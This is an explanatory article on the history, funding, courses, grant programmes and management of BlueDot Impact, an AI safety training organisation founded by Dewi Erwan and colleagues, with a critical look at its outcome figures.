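More recent statements suggest that the choice between size and selection has become less stark. BlueDot Impact's *startup studio* estimates that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety and argues that the number needs to reach 100,000 by 2030. BlueDot trains thousands of people a year but tries to place those with the highest potential in important jobs. Erwan also mentors people at MATS, an AI safety training programme, and wants some of them to recruit from particular groups. MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)* gives elite military units, winners of mathematics olympiads and product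 managers at fast-growing startups as examples. Recruiting this way avoids judging people by a few lines on an application form, but it assumes that people who excel at something else will also be good at AI safety.

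## How did the course become BlueDot Impact, and what has Erwan done there?

When Erwan and his colleagues set up BlueDot Impact in August 2022, they were already teaching alternative proteins and AI governance as well as technical AI safety. The format carried over easily because every course needed a reading list, facilitators and weekly times that suited everyone, and the scripts that sorted people into cohorts could work for any subject. It was harder to find someone like Ngo to choose the readings.

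### Leaving EA Cambridge

Erwan, Bernardi and Will Saunter co-founded BlueDot Impact. Erwan and Bernardi had run the 2022 alignment course together. When Erwan announced the new organisation later that year, he described the founders as the team mainly responsible for earlier rounds of the AGI safety and alternative protein courses. He wrote that they had created BlueDot Impact "so that we could focus solely on the courses". Separating the courses from EA Cambridge made sense because EA Cambridge had a local community and other programmes to look after, while most participants in the summer 2021 course lived abroad.

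The announced purpose was to increase the number of people working on some of the world's most pressing problems "in an informed way". Erwan believed that many people had the interest and the skills but wanted more support before taking "the career-switching leap". He thought more of them would take it if they spent several weeks with others in the same position, studying a field and looking at the jobs in it. Participants would also engage "deeply and critically" with the literature, which echoes his earlier hope that they would make up their own minds.

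The founders had already spent some months changing the courses. They worked with teaching experts to make discussions more engaging, and made course design more formal and more open to participants and facilitators. They also built systems to help participants meet useful contacts, collected opportunities for them to pursue afterwards, and formed a lasting team. Much of this addressed Erwan's own complaints about the summer 2021 round.

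AGI Safety Fundamentals kept its name at first. When applications opened for the round starting in February 2023, the organisers said that BlueDot Impact now ran the course and that a governance course would follow early in the year.

### The other BlueDot

A commenter on the announcement questioned the name because another project in biosecurity (work to prevent pandemics and biological attacks) was already using it. Erwan replied that he did not expect significant problems. The team had discussed it with the other BlueDot in August and September and had consulted advisers inside and outside biosecurity. He added that most people would see the individual course names anyway, and that the team always said "BlueDot Impact", never just "BlueDot". He had been thinking about names since the summer of 2021, and this one was the clear favourite among the team and the people they surveyed.

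Another commenter asked whether the other BlueDot had been happy about this, or whether Erwan's team had gone ahead despite an objection. Nobody answered in the thread. Erwan's wording fits either possibility, though he would probably have mentioned it if the other BlueDot had agreed. A third commenter, who had both BlueDots in their biosecurity network, was "a little annoyed".

The overlap has since grown, because BlueDot Impact began teaching biosecurity in 2023 and its staff now routinely call it BlueDot. BlueDot Impact later wrote that it is "NOT the Canadian infectious disease tracking company" of the same name, presumably the project the commenters had in mind, nor a note-taking app in San Francisco.

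### How the teaching changed

By 2024, BlueDot had dealt with the scheduling work and facilitator shortage that had held the course back. According to BlueDot Impact, software now assessed applications, collected people's free hours, formed cohorts and let participants switch between them. A course's logistics took about a fifth of one person's working time instead of all of it.

BlueDot now recruited Teaching Fellows, who each worked half-time to full-time and led five to ten courses. It required candidates to lead a mock discussion before taking them on, and trained them further afterwards. This probably made the discussions more consistent, but it gave fewer participants the chance to learn by teaching.

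Participants marked each reading as complete and rated it on BlueDot's own learning platform, and staff tracked who came to each session. When attendance in a cohort fell too low, staff disbanded it and moved the remaining members to more active groups. Erwan had planned something like this after the summer 2021 round.

BlueDot also looked for participants beyond the AI safety and EA mailing lists. BlueDot Impact's *Blog* lists six posts from May to August 2024 about advertising or where applicants came from, including LinkedIn, Twitter, Reddit and Politico. People who arrive through an advert are less likely to have already been planning to work on AI safety. Fewer of them may change career, but each change is better evidence that the course made a difference.

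### What the 2022 participants did next

Erwan published his main evidence of the courses' effect in May 2024. Staff had judged from application forms which of the 342 people offered places on the 2022 alignment course were already working on AI safety. They then searched for everyone online and sent a survey in January 2024. They counted 18 people working on AI safety at the start and 123 working on it roughly full-time two years later. Erwan gave the second figure as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

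That increase overstates the course's effect, because 85 of the 105 extra people had written in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. Erwan argued that the course helped these 85 find good jobs sooner and do better work in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans, and he credited the course with their change of direction. He wrote in one place that "most of the 20" would not otherwise be in AI safety, but he counted all 20 in the conclusion.

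At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or roughly £7,500 for each of those 20 people. That would be a very good result, but the estimate of 20 depends on a judgement about what each person would have done otherwise. Someone with no career plan in January 2022 might well have turned to AI safety after ChatGPT came out that November, even without the course. But some of the 85 might never have entered the field without help, so 20 could also be too low.

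Also, the 342 people had received offers but may not all have attended. As in summer 2021, the rejected applicants (108 this time) could have served as a rough comparison group, and looking them up online would not have required a survey.

BlueDot also had a stake in the result. Three weeks after the review, Erwan published a case for supporting the organisation from 2024 to 2026, and a large grant followed in August. The count is still far more informative than the number of people taught, but an outside check would have been useful.

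### Who pays for it

The main known funder is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Its support began in June 2022, two months before the founders set up the new organisation. In July 2023, it recommended a grant of £300,000 (about $389,000) for general support.

For the 2024 grant, Open Philanthropy (2024) originally recommended £3,867,018 over two years, then worth almost $5 million. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's advice, now lists the award to BlueDot Impact as $2,468,511 and notes that the amount changed in February 2025. The new amount is almost exactly half the original, so the funder may have dropped the second year's money because it was planning a larger grant, but it gave no reason. BlueDot's timeline still lists $5 million for 2024.

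Good Ventures reports that the larger grant was $25,649,888 over three years, and its *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* dates it to June 2025. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, received $954,911 the same month. The funder had clearly come to see BlueDot as one of the main ways to bring people into the field.

By late November 2026, BlueDot Impact said it had raised $71 million in total. The grants of 2023, 2024 and 2025 account for about $28.5 million of that. Much of the rest must be recent, since the total was $35 million when BlueDot said it had trained just over 5,000 people.

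The funder's descriptions of BlueDot changed along with the amounts. In 2023 and 2024, the funder said BlueDot ran courses "aimed at helping people increase the impact of their careers", which could apply to almost any good cause. In 2025, it described BlueDot's mission as building the workforce needed "to safely navigate transformative AI".

### The turn towards AI

Staff at BlueDot Impact redesigned the courses in 2025, after OpenAI's o3 model convinced them that AI progress had sped up. They interviewed more than 50 experts and planned a set of courses based on defence in depth, the idea that society needs several layers of protection in case one fails. The layers ranged from technical alignment to helping society withstand harm AI might cause. BlueDot planned to hire a specialist to design and run each track, which was more expensive than its earlier approach of having Ngo design the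 AI safety curriculum.

In November 2026, BlueDot Impact offered four main courses, each taking 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several:

- **AGI Strategy**, where most people start, covers where AI is heading and what it would take for things to go well.
- **Technical AI Safety** is for technical people who want to align, control or constrain AI models.
- **Frontier AI Governance** deals with what governments can do.
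- **Biosecurity** concentrates on defending against biological threats that AI makes worse.

BlueDot no longer lists alternative proteins, which were half of its business in 2022, and it also leaves them out of its short histories of itself. The 2022 announcement was about pressing problems in general, but four years later even the biosecurity course is partly about AI. BlueDot still advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve, but they now have a much narrower range to choose from.

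Erwan had earlier hoped that local groups would run the course in person, and that has worked better. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* follows BlueDot's curriculum on five Monday evenings in November and December 2026, with 10 to 12 people in a room and discussion in English or French.

### Grants, founders and MATS

By April 2026, BlueDot Impact had concluded that "training alone isn't enough". It now funds people who want to enter the field, including journalists and founders. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists the totals below, and the averages are calculated from them.

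| Type of grant | Size of each grant | Total awarded | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | Up to $20,000 | $4.3 million | 1,359 | About $3,200 |
| Career transition | $20,000 to $200,000 | $5.3 million | 84 | About $63,000 |
| Media | $20,000 to $200,000 | $803,000 | 11 | About $73,000 |
| Seed | $20,000 to $200,000 | $1.5 million | 19 | About $79,000 |

Rapid grants pay for things like small projects and events. Erwan had already wondered in 2021 about paying participants with ambitious projects. Career transition grants let people leave their jobs and work full-time on changing careers for a set period. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, recipients might produce research, fill a gap in their skills or test a career they are unsure about. An application takes about 45 minutes and a decision about two weeks, which is quick for grants of up to $200,000.

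BlueDot also wants to create organisations for people to work in. Its first courses had sent participants into a field with few jobs. In one experiment, staff spent three weeks studying stockpiles of protective equipment for pandemics and interviewed more than 50 experts before recruiting anyone. They then looked for people who had already founded several companies, because they thought other AI safety incubators relied on junior talent.

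BlueDot Impact's *Programs* describes two other routes. Incubator Week brings potential co-founders to San Francisco for five days to find out whether they work well together, with up to $200,000 in funding. The Deep Field Fellowship, due to begin in February 2027, gives people eight weeks of full-time study and covers their flights, housing and food. This is much more intensive than the online courses, which take 90 minutes a week on Zoom, but it can serve only a small fraction of the people who take them.

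Erwan does similar work as a mentor at MATS. A fellow who wants to start an AI safety company begins by working out how things might go wrong, picks one threat, and looks for a promising response that suits their skills. By the end, the fellow should have a first strategy they can use to recruit a founding team and raise money. Other fellows can work on field-building, such as running workshops for policymakers. Fellows spend the first week or two choosing a project and the rest of their time carrying it out.

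Erwan is open to people from many backgrounds but wants them to be "willing to work very hard" and to communicate well. In BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, he interviewed Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, who had left academic physics for AI safety.

### How Erwan runs the organisation

BlueDot had four staff in 2025 and doubled to eight within four months, according to its job advertisement *Head of Operations*. By late 2026 it had 20 staff, had moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco, and planned to reach 50 staff within a year.

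Erwan gives these people unusual freedom with money. He explained in BlueDot Impact's *Act in BlueDot's best interest* that those five words have been the whole expense policy since 2024. Staff may spend any amount on the organisation's work without approval. If someone asks for an event's budget, Erwan tells them the bank balance and repeats the policy. He borrowed the idea from Netflix.

Staff also value their time at $10 a minute when deciding what to buy. By that rule, the $479-a-month pairing tool that the organisers went without in 2021 would have been worth buying if it saved them 48 minutes a month.

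Most checks on spending happen after the money is spent. Leaders and the operations team can review all spending, and the board sees Erwan's. Tax rules still require some receipts, and personal benefits have yearly limits. Erwan expects a few bad decisions but thinks they do less harm than making everyone wait for permission.

Erwan's best example is the grant programmes. In 2025, a team member noticed that people in the community needed small amounts of money quickly and worked out how to provide it legally. The career transition grants began in much the same way. His example of a new head of growth, who spent more than $100,000 on YouTube sponsorships within weeks of joining, is less convincing because he did not mention how many participants this brought in.

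He admitted that the policy would do more harm than good in most organisations, because it depends on staff who understand the strategy, have good judgement and tell each other when something looks wrong. Growing from 20 to 50 people will test this, since most of the staff will then be new.

### Ten thousand people taught

BlueDot had trained over 7,000 people by April 2026 and more than 10,000 by November. These figures show that the courses are popular and that the organisation can run them on a large scale, but they don't measure how many participants changed career.

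BlueDot also claims on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. This figure measures outcomes, but it comes without a definition of an impactful role or an estimate of how many graduates would have found one anyway. It is also hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other numbers. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500 people, but BlueDot says on the page for its technical course that hundreds of its alumni now work on making AI go well. The figure also seems high for the size of the field, since BlueDot introduced an October 2026 podcast interview with Erwan with an estimate that two to three thousand people worldwide work full-time on the problem.

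The 25% may cover only recent courses, or only people who finished, and it may include jobs outside AI safety. Any of these would remove the contradiction, but multiplying the two headline figures would not give a reliable result. The 20 career changes from 2022 are still the more careful estimate of the course's effect, but they come from a version that BlueDot has since replaced.

Independent assessments are scarce. The size of the grants suggests that the main funder, Coefficient Giving, was impressed, but its short public notes contain no evaluation. It describes one person, Alexandra Souly, who was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot course. She came to see AI safety as urgent and decided to change career, and a grant from Coefficient Giving then let her leave her job and take a master's degree. This is a single success chosen by the funder, so it doesn't show how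 often the courses lead to new careers.

Into AI Safety's *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025) covered some common criticisms of the field, including elitism, echo chambers and a tendency to exclude people. Ang, a BlueDot staff member, discussed how its strategy tried to reduce them. The host had enjoyed working for BlueDot as a contract facilitator and encouraged listeners to apply for its jobs, so was hardly neutral.
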